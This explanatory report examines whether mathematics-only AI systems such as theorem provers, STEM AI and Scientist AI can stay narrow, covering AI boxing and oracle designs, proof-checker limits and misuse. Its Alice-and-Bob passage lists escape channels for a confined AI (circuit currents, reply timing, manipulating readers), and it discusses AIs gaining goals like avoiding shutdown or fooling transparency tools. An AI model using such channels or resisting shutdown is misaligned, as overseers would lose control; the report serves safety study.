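# Can AI built for mathematics and theoretical science stay narrow once its results are used?

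## What is a narrow theoretical research AI, and what would it mean for it to stay narrow?

A theoretical research AI is a system that people use to produce mathematical or scientific results, such as proofs, algorithms, theories and designs on paper. It does not run experiments, move money or operate machinery. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, have proposed confining very capable AI to this kind of work. They hope that a system which only proves theorems or proposes theories can do little harm, however good it becomes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called STEM AI, which learns only from abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems and has no models of humans. An older idea with a similar appeal is the oracle, a system that only answers questions.

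That hope depends heavily on what "narrow" means, and people use the word of AI systems in several senses. Distinguishing these senses requires some background on how the systems work.

### How mathematical AI systems learn

Most current AI systems for mathematics are language models or contain one. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run enormous quantities of text through the model and adjust the numbers to make its predictions more accurate. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It leaves the model with a broad stock of information, because predicting text takes some knowledge of its subject,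 whether that is chemistry in a textbook or people in a quarrel. A model trained this broadly and usable for many tasks is called a general-purpose model.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored better. Mathematics suits this method because a computer can often do the grading. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, a forum post written after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, bases its forecast largely on this. Researchers have needed relatively little effort to surpass human level where automatic scoring is easy, as in board games.

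The strictest grader available is a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement. The best known in AI research is Lean. A user writes a theorem in Lean's language, then applies tactics, small programs that transform the current hypotheses and goals, until no goals remain. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that this process builds a "proof term", a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion, and that a core component of Lean called the kernel verifies it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) uses the result of this check directly as a training signal, without a human judge. The reward R(x, y) is 1 if the candidate proof y proves the statement x, and 0 otherwise.

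An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them based on what it observes. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a memory, and feeds the result of each action back into it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three properties that come in degrees. Intelligence covers knowledge and reasoning. Affordances are the ways a system can affect the world; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, even if they are highly intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that humans are in danger of losing control of an AI system only if it has all three.

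Proving a theorem already involves some planning, since a prover must choose a sequence of steps that ends at the theorem. Agentic planning goes further and involves working out and carrying out multi-step actions in an environment outside the problem. A chess program, for example, plans many moves ahead but can't act outside the game.

A dual-use result is a finding that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. The term comes from the governance of biology. The World Health Organization (WHO) applies the idea to research in engineering and information technology as well as the life sciences, and includes both inadvertent and deliberate misuse.

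### Four meanings of "narrow"

AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, shows how hard it can be to say whether an AI is narrow. Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026) gives it as a prominent example of specialised scientific AI, the category for systems built around narrowly defined tasks. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues lists AlphaFold 3, the latest version it covers, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt a model of this type to other tasks, such as designing new peptides. Both are right about the software, but Jedlička classifies it by the job it was built for, and the safety report by the range of things people can do with it.

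The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines narrow AI as AI that is trained for a specific task and has correspondingly limited knowledge. In practice, a system can be narrow in one of these ways but not the other, and two other features that matter for safety can also vary independently. It helps to ask separately what a system was trained on, what it is rewarded for, what it can do, and what its results lead to.

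**Training data.** AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, was trained on data about as narrow as a capable system can use. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) sampled nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises, used a rule-based engine to deduce what followed from them, and kept more than 100 million distinct theorems with their proofs. They then trained a language model from scratch on these proofs, none of which were written by humans. The model suggests points and lines to add to a figure, and the deduction engine works out the rest of the proof. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. But training a model on narrow data does not guarantee that its effects will be narrow. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 article, discusses models trained largely on biological sequences,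 structures and images rather than human language. Such a model, if it can design antibodies to bind an influenza protein, can also help someone make a viral protein bind more tightly to the cells the virus infects.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* trains a large language model that could already write some proofs, and rewards it only according to whether Lean accepts its proof. This kind of training can make a model much better at Lean without removing what else it learned in pretraining. A narrow reward therefore limits what developers are trying to teach, but it is weaker evidence about what the model knows after training.

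AlphaProof, built by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, can act only by submitting tactics (proof steps) in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs, and an attempt ends when a proof succeeds or time runs out. Its training was broader. Hubert and colleagues pretrained its network on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text. They also used a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to turn roughly one million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones for practice.

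AlphaProof also shows that "able to do" covers both the actions that the surrounding software permits and the skill stored in the network, which remains if somebody changes the software. A general-purpose model behind an interface that accepts only Lean will produce only Lean, but the same model may behave very differently with a browser. This distinction matters in practice because mathematical results do not always come from systems built for mathematics. Jedlička notes that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a long-standing geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős.

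**Consequences.** A result has narrow consequences if its effects stay within the domain that produced it. A drug-design model that only proposes molecules can be narrow by every other measure and still have broad consequences. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, describes how a group reversed such a model's scoring so that it favoured predicted toxicity. In under six hours, the model generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity. Nobody synthesised or tested the molecules, so the demonstration shows how easily people can redirect the search, but not how toxic the new structures are. A person also had to change the model's objective. The influenza case is harder to guard against in that respect, because the user can ask for a different binding without changing the model.

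"Staying narrow" can refer to the AI system itself or to how people use its results. The system would stay narrow if training it on one domain never gave it skills or aims that reach beyond that domain. Whether the use of its results stays narrow depends on everyone who obtains them, including what they know and what resources they own.

### A system that only proves theorems

An example helps keep these claims apart. Suppose a developer trains a system from scratch only on formal mathematics, meaning statements and proofs in the language of a proof assistant. The system itself produced many of them earlier. The data include no web pages, conversation or descriptions of the physical world. The reward is 1 when the checker accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. Users can submit a formal statement and get back a machine-checked proof or disproof, or submit a formal specification and get back an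 algorithm with a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification. The system has no network connection, and its only tool is the checker. This report calls it the proof-only system.

Proofs and algorithms are closely related. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a constructive proof that every input has a suitable output is also a program for computing that output. One commenter on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* concluded that a superhuman constructive mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer too, at least in functional programming. This is slightly overstated, because the correspondence does not make the program efficient, and somebody still has to write down formally what the program should do. But it does explain why a machine that only does proofs might deliver working software.

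The same post describes a system that, given a problem, returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. The case is only worth studying at roughly this strength, because a weak prover would be safe simply for lack of ability.

No published system matches the description exactly. AlphaGeometry comes closest in its training data, but its formal language can't express geometric inequalities, let alone number theory. AlphaProof comes closest in its permitted actions, but it relied on a general-purpose model for its problem set. That reliance may be hard to avoid. The forum post expresses doubt that anything purely formal could capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting, and a prover without that sense could spend its training on uninteresting truths, of which there are endlessly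 many. Developers would therefore feel some pressure to reintroduce human language.

The proof-only system is an idealisation, deliberately chosen to make staying narrow easier. Its data, reward and permitted actions are narrow by definition, but that leaves open which skills it develops and what effects its results have once they are used. If even this system cannot be confined, less restricted versions are unlikely to be. But confining it would not show that a general-purpose model used for mathematics would also stay narrow.

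### Three routes to large-scale harm

In this literature, catastrophic risk means a risk of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. A theorem prover could contribute to such harm in three main ways.

*People may use its results harmfully.* In this case the system works as its developers intended, and the user causes the harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own proposal, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities. They expect that people could misuse it to design bioweapons or improve explosives. The proof-only system offers no chemistry or biology directly. A more obvious misuse would be breaking cryptography, which protects data by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. The forum post lists cryptography among the fields that superhuman mathematics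 would affect most, alongside formal verification, the use of proofs to show that software does what it should. Formal verification mainly helps defenders, so the same prover could strengthen some systems while exposing others.

*The system may acquire general planning ability or goals.* In this case, the system itself stops being narrow. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI companies chose mathematics because "it's a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". If he is right, the companies are counting on transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task from training on another, which people who want a contained prover have to hope does not happen. The forum post is less certain, treating transfer as a significant possibility but observing that specialised mathematical talent carries over only modestly in humans and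 that machine learning usually does worse. Even a system with general skill and goals would need some way to act on those goals, and the proof-only system has very few. Bengio and colleagues point out in the Scientist AI paper that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who operate it.

*Its results may feed other automated systems.* The Scientist AI paper describes how a user could build an agent around a non-agentic model by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, having other software carry out each answer, and returning the new observations in the next question. Something similar can happen unintentionally in an automated research pipeline, a chain of software and sometimes laboratory machines that turns AI-generated results into tests, products or further research with little human review. Parts of such pipelines exist.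 Jedlička describes ChemAgents, a robotic chemist built around a language model, which reads the literature, designs and runs experiments, and revises its plans. In one project, it used data from 100 automated experiments to optimise a catalyst containing five metals. A prover could supply algorithms to a pipeline like that, or to the software that trains the next generation of AI models.

These routes can combine, for example if a person with bad intentions connects the prover to the pipeline. The routes still need to be examined separately, because a measure that blocks one may not affect another. Cutting off a system's network access limits what it can do directly, but doesn't stop a user from copying out a proof by hand.

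The answer matters for both the benefits and the risks of advanced AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that companies and countries are racing to build general-purpose agents that nobody yet knows how to control, and that those who hold back risk falling behind. They hope that a safer way to get many of the same benefits would make it easier for governments to agree on limits. Hubinger thought that even a system confined to technical problems could bring very large benefits, including cures for major illnesses and economic gains that might exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. In the same discussion, he warned that technology from such a system could make other advanced AI much easier to build without making that AI any more likely to be safe.

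## Why have some researchers expected such systems to be safe?

The idea of confining AI to theoretical work grew out of an older dispute about whether a very intelligent program must be an agent.

### Tools and oracles

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He complained that the institute simply assumed a very capable AI would be an agent that tries to maximise a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Most software doesn't work that way. Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than he could by scoring them on distance and likely traffic. It displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. The program has no goal that tricking the user would serve.

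Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in a single step of the program. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its probable effects, and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought, though not with high confidence, that the nature of intelligence allows this separation. He also distinguished his tool, which has no goals of its own, from the oracles that the institute's researchers discussed. They mostly imagined an oracle as an agent with its own goals, which people keep in a box and force to answer questions.

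Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "show the user a plan" is simple in English but not in code. A program needs some standard for choosing among many possible explanations, and if that standard rewards accurate predictions, the program can do well by making its predictions come true. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is certain and close, the patient gives up and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost. He also doubted that people could check the answers. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, nobody could verify unaided that the protein would fold as predicted.

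Both objections are weaker against a mathematical tool than against a general planner. The proof-only system described earlier scores a point when the checker accepts a proof, regardless of what a reader believes or does afterwards, so it would gain nothing from a misleading explanation. Its users also don't have to trust the system that a proof is correct, because the checker verifies it.

Another of Yudkowsky's points does apply to mathematics. Computer scientists needed about 30 years to develop a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that could improve on results like that would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Karnofsky's picture of one calculation followed by one display fits such a machine less well, because the calculation may include building new programs. Yudkowsky also disputed that software mostly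 advises people. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place their own orders, because asking a human each time would be too slow or too expensive. People may soon let even a safe tool act without asking them if they find that step inconvenient.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed both designs. Narrow oracles with superhuman ability already exist, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* gives Bostrom's example of a calculator. Bostrom thought an oracle that could answer any question in ordinary language would be as hard to build as general AI, and that anyone who managed it could probably also build a system with a decent understanding of human intentions. His concern about tools, according to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of the book, was that a powerful search for an answer can find dangerous solutions or develop agent-like behaviour that nobody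 planned. On this view, a formal prover would still carry the risks of search, even though it doesn't have to answer questions in ordinary language.

### Controlling what the system knows

Developers who can't tell what an opaque system is trying to do may still be able to limit what it knows. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) developed this idea for a deliberately difficult case, in which AI can already improve itself, nobody understands its internals, and commercial pressure ensures that people will use it anyway. He proposed that such an AI build the most compact system that could still learn well. (MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest encoding.) This compression removes facts, because they take up space and a teacher can easily supply them later.

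Once those facts are gone, the system can't deduce them, however intelligent it is. The vocabulary of Chinese doesn't follow from general principles, and a good deal of chemistry depends on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. A compact learner would mostly keep knowledge from mathematics, logic and the other formal sciences. Drexler argued that compression also tends to remove specific plans for acting in the outside world, because they contain a lot of information that a general learner doesn't need. Developers could then teach separate copies one speciality each, record everything they put in, and restart from a saved copy so that nothing built up from task to task. His examples included superintelligent theorem provers.

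This is probably the best argument for the safety of a prover trained only on formal mathematics. However able it becomes, it won't learn its operator's name or the layout of the building's computer network from theorems about prime numbers. But Drexler thought it might be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from informal material. He also warned that people could combine safe specialist systems into a risky one.

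In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) urged caution about designs for advanced AI that model humans, and asked for more work on designs that don't. Deceiving someone requires a fairly good idea of what that person will notice, believe and do. A system that has learned almost nothing about people lacks this knowledge, even if it excels at physics.

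Garrabrant later gave another reason, which is that overseers might be able to detect when such a system is thinking about humans. Many methods for making AI safe train it on human judgements, so it learns about humans even when the methods work as intended. He had no hope of distinguishing a system that was legitimately working with human judgements from one that was trying to manipulate the humans, because the two might look so similar inside. But he thought 20 years of serious effort might be enough to distinguish a model thinking about physics from a model thinking about humans. That test is much cruder, because it only requires checking whether the network's internal state carries any statistical information about people, not what the system intends.

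Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who debated the idea with him, agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people. But he thought general reasoning is so much easier to learn from humans than from scratch that he would probably bet against anyone training a broadly capable scientific AI without learning from humans, although AlphaFold showed that this can work in particular cases. Shah also distinguished grading only a system's results, which can give it very little information about humans, from grading its reasoning, which gives it a great deal. A proof checker grades only results, so it suits Kumar and Garrabrant's approach well. But people then can't correct how the system reasons, which Shah considered a valuable kind of oversight.

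### STEM AI

Hubinger cited Kumar and Garrabrant's argument as the main attraction of STEM AI. The developer trains the model only on abstract technical problems, and uses transparency tools, which show what a neural network is computing, to ensure that it isn't reasoning about anything else. If the tools reveal a problem before deployment, the developer can discard the model and start again. When discussing a different proposal, Hubinger doubted that transparency tools would catch a model that was actively trying to fool them. That should be harder for a model that has no information about its inspectors, so restricting the training should also make the inspection more reliable.

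He judged each of his 11 proposals on four questions, two about safety and two about whether anyone would adopt it.

A training objective is outer aligned if people would be happy with a model that really did pursue it. Hubinger thought the objective for STEM AI probably was not, because the best possible problem-solver would acquire instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any objective and would put it at odds with humans. The proposal therefore depends on inner alignment, which concerns what training actually produces. Hubinger saw two ways to keep training from producing such a solver. Developers could try to prevent the model from optimising, meaning searching internally for whatever best achieves some objective. Or they could allow optimisation but make sure that it is myopic, so that the model chooses each output by a fixed standard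 and ignores what the output will later cause. He expected the absence of human models to help in both cases, because modelling an agent makes a model more likely to become agentic itself.

Banning optimisation seems a poor fit for a theorem prover, whose job is to search for proofs. Myopia fits better, since whether the checker accepts a proof is a fixed standard. But someone would still have to verify that the trained network follows that standard rather than another that produced the same proofs during training.

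A method is training-competitive if a leading developer could use it without losing its lead. In 2020, Hubinger left open whether this proposal met that standard, because the answer depended on how hard scientific problems would be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. Hubinger considered this one of the proposal's biggest difficulties, since much valuable work isn't science or engineering. But he thought the technical gains might be large enough to give their owner a decisive strategic advantage, which could fund heavy investment in aligning other kinds of AI.

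Hubinger raised two objections to his own proposal. One is that a model that considers only problems inside its sandbox could still produce other models that consider things outside it, and safety guarantees about the original model wouldn't automatically apply to them. He regarded this as a general problem, but an especially bad one for STEM AI. The proof-only system could have this problem too. A user might submit a formal specification for a learning algorithm and receive a program that provably meets it. Given the data, that program might learn about millions of people, even though the prover had never considered any.

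Hubinger's other objection was that STEM AI could speed up other AI without making it safer, which would be a problem even if the model were perfectly safe. The safety guarantee depends on the model never reasoning about humans, but working out how to align AI with humans requires reasoning about them. STEM AI was therefore the only one of the 11 proposals that could not help with alignment research. Hubinger suggested using the system to work on technologies that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (reproducing the workings of a brain in a computer), but he was unsure whether this would be possible or useful.

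### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed instead an AI that would have no goals and would not act. In *AI Scientists* (2023), he compared it to a human specialist in pure physics who never does an experiment. The AI would read the whole scientific literature, including the results of other people's experiments, and might well have theories about why humans behave as they do. He argued that if AI can be very useful without acting autonomously in the world, people can have those benefits without first solving the alignment problem.

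The mathematics behind the proposal is Bayesian inference. The system weights each theory T, given data D, by

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T),

where P(D | T) measures how well the theory predicts the data and P(T) is a prior that favours simple theories. In the usual version, the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, it gets about a thousandth of the weight. To answer a question, the system averages the answers of all the theories by weight. The averaging matters for safety. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that some action will be a disaster. Ordinary training may settle on either theory and be confident in it, whereas the average reports a substantial chance of disaster.

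In 2023 Bengio assigned generating theories and answering questions to separate neural networks. He called the first the AI Scientist and considered it the safest kind of AI. He called the second the AI Agent, because somebody can always ask it how to achieve a goal and then follow the answer. The 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues includes both functions in what it calls Scientist AI. That makes the system more useful, but it also lets people act on its answers, which was Bengio's reason for calling the question-answering network an agent.

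The plan's argument for safety uses the three components of agency introduced earlier: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence, greatly reduce the affordances and eliminate the goals. Removing any one of the three should prevent most loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues restrict two in case one restriction fails.

Some researchers would limit such a system's output to a probability, which gives it fewer ways to act on the world. Each question has exactly one correct probability, given the theories and the data, so a fully trained system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Users can also ask for a prediction about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist, which prevents forecasts that come true because people believe them.

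A system has goals, in the sense used here, if it prefers one outcome to another. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning. A classifier that only learns accurate probabilities has none, but it gains one if its designers give one category double weight. A language model trained only to predict text also has no goals in this sense, though reinforcement learning from human ratings typically gives it some. Scientist AI's training objective is fixed in advance and unconnected to real-world events, and the system keeps no memory between questions.

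By this standard, AlphaProof resembles the chess program. Training rewarded it for finishing proofs, so it acts to reach one outcome rather than another inside its small environment. Bengio and colleagues discuss narrow agents of this general kind separately and conclude that people might operate them safely if their capabilities are limited enough. This claim is weaker than the one they make for Scientist AI, and it gives less assurance as a prover becomes more capable.

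Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). In July 2026 its researchers published a formal safety case. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start by rewriting most of the training text as records of who said what, so that "X" becomes "this author wrote X". The system would estimate separately whether X is true. If a person in the data expresses a wish to survive, the system would treat that as a fact to explain, not a style to imitate. Proven theorems and the results of executed programs can go in directly as facts, which makes mathematics one of the easier subjects for this method.

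The other main requirement is consequence invariance. Training may never favour one version of the predictor over another because of what happened, or would happen, when people used its answers. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but nothing in training pushes it to prefer some effects to others. The safety case then bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

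P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training makes any of them more likely. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Suppose, for illustration, that one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most a thousand times more common. The chance of getting one would then be at most one in a million. The researchers expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false safety judgements that all fit together, and they expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. The case for safety depends on these two expectations, which the researchers have supported with argument but not yet with measurements.

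LawZero's public announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with proposed experiments to test them. The paper lists requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished algorithm. The case also does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

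That last gap matters for research because discovery involves searching and trying things out. The design puts any agency this needs into separate code that people can inspect and a guardrail checks. The guardrail is the predictor itself. It estimates the chance that releasing an answer or taking an action will cause harm, and the system blocks any whose estimated risk exceeds a set threshold. LawZero now describes the whole system as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator, and is researching agentic extensions.

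### Four separate safety mechanisms

These proposals rely on four mechanisms. A system may have some without the others, and they can't always be combined. Scientist AI reads about people, so its safety can't also depend on ignorance of them. STEM AI's ignorance of people prevents it from helping with alignment. The proof-only system has the first, second and fourth mechanisms in the table by design. It is less clear whether it has the third, because it learns by reinforcement.

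| Mechanism | Where it appears | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of people | Drexler's specialists, *Thoughts on Human Models*, STEM AI | Human knowledge enters through the training data, or through another model that the system creates |
| Few affordances | Karnofsky's tool, Scientist AI | A person or another program carries out the answers |
| No goals | Karnofsky's tool, Scientist AI | Training, or the search for an answer, produces preferences about outcomes |
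| Checkable output | Karnofsky's tool, which displays its reasoning, and provability oracles, which release only machine-checked proofs | The answer is correct but harmful, or the check covers less than users assume |

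## Does a proof checker make the output safe?

Users of the proof-only system don't have to trust it, because a separate program can check every proof it returns. How much safety this provides depends on what the program checks.

### What the checker guarantees

Lean's kernel, the component that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) notes that people generally leave this checking to computers because it involves so many steps. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add extra axioms, but Lean keeps track of both.

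Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a deceptive AI or Hales wrote it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes the elaborator, which prepares a written proof for the kernel, as untrusted by design. Someone submitting a malicious proof could bypass the elaborator and write the proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad steps on its own.

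The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the function that encodes the prime numbers, put this to the test in November 2026. The number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI model, Claude. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out, there was no paper, only Lean code. A day later, Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They gave four grounds:

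- Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Nobody had to understand the argument to do any of this.

### Whether the statement means what people think

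The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false. It lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

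No proof of a false statement could pass the proof checker's kernel, so the mistake would eventually show. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a project to formalise statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of an AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites, until a human found counterexamples. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to notice, because its proof will pass.

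The obvious remedy is to read the statement carefully, but statements can be very long. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the classification's 26 exceptional cases. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed the code did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

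A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the ordinary-language version is correct either. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial, along with a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly. When they asked it to put the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the right factors, and Lean accepted the result. They also found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, but an engineer who takes an intermediate result from the paper rather than the code can't rely on Lean's check.

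### Whether the checker has bugs

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because a bug made it possible to prove a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it too. Developers released a fix one hour after the bug was reported.

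In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replied, in effect, that fooling both the kernel and the independent checker nanoda had taken two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. An OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity then helped find several more kernel bugs, and nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for using a second checker, although the bugs came from a deliberate search, not from false proofs that people had believed.

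By October, Lean came with a checker called con-leche, which has its own formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) notes that users still have to assume that the underlying set theory is consistent and that the compiler and supporting software work. A second version in another programming language reduces the risk from faulty software. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to. Bugs are now probably the smallest gap in the guarantee, at least for people who run several up-to-date checkers.

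### Whether a true result is harmless

Suppose the statement is right and the checker has no bugs. A user asks the proof-only system for a program that factors any 2,048-bit number in at most 2⁵⁰ steps, which would take one ordinary processor a few days. The system returns a program and a proof that the program meets this specification, and Lean accepts the proof.

In RSA, a widely used encryption method, each public key includes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key, then read messages meant for its owner or forge the owner's signature. No fast factoring method for ordinary computers is public, although AI systems found other weaknesses in cryptography during 2026. The user in this example would have such a method, and the proof would guarantee that it worked on every key of that size, so an attacker wouldn't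 need to test it.

A proof checker tests whether a proof follows the rules of logic. It doesn't assess whether the result could cause harm, so a harmful result can pass even when every part of the system works as intended.

### The provability oracle

One response is to keep the proof inside the machine and release only the checker's verdict. The best-known design is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. It appears at the end of an imagined conversation between Alice, who wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways it could do harm.

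Alice first seals the AI's computer in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob suggests that the AI might send other signals by controlling the currents in the computer's circuits. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but it could still manipulate the person reading its answers. Bob says that even if nobody tells the AI about humans, it may deduce a lot from its own code. Alice limits each answer to a few bits, or yes-or-no choices. Bob objects that the AI could vary how long it takes to reply, so she fixes the timing as well.

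Alice now wants to ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob wouldn't trust even a one-bit answer, because an AI with bad goals could choose the policy that helps a future hostile AI. Making the answer short doesn't help if the question is important and the AI can choose either answer.

Alice's last design takes away that freedom. People choose a theorem in advance and the AI submits a proof. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and then thermite destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work but says the design is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where most of the mathematical work is thinking of theorems, not proving them. He estimates that the oracle would have advanced his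 field by a week or a month. An AI that could also suggest theorems would be more useful, but it would again have many ways to influence how people design future AI.

People now know the answer to Alice's question, and her hope that such a machine could greatly advance mathematics looks reasonable. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres took roughly 20 years of human labour and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Bob had already granted that some fields of mathematics might end up decades ahead. His claim was about averting catastrophe, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against it.

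Today's provers also return far more than one bit. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis a few months earlier, which failed but improved a longstanding result on how many of the zeta function's zeros must obey the hypothesis. A provability oracle would have output 0 and nothing about that improvement. When AI proved in October 2026 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, people could have learned that from a one-bit answer, but not how the faster algorithm worked.

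"Useless" is too strong for software, though. In *We have proof automation now*, Adam Langley (2026) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel whose engineers spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it. He observes that once the statement is right, in principle it matters only that a proof exists. A company could therefore write a program and a specification, ask the oracle whether the program meets the specification, and get most of the benefit from a one-bit, yes-or-no answer. More secure software would reduce some risks from AI, even if it fell well short of the decisive protection Bob was looking for.

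### How much an answer can carry

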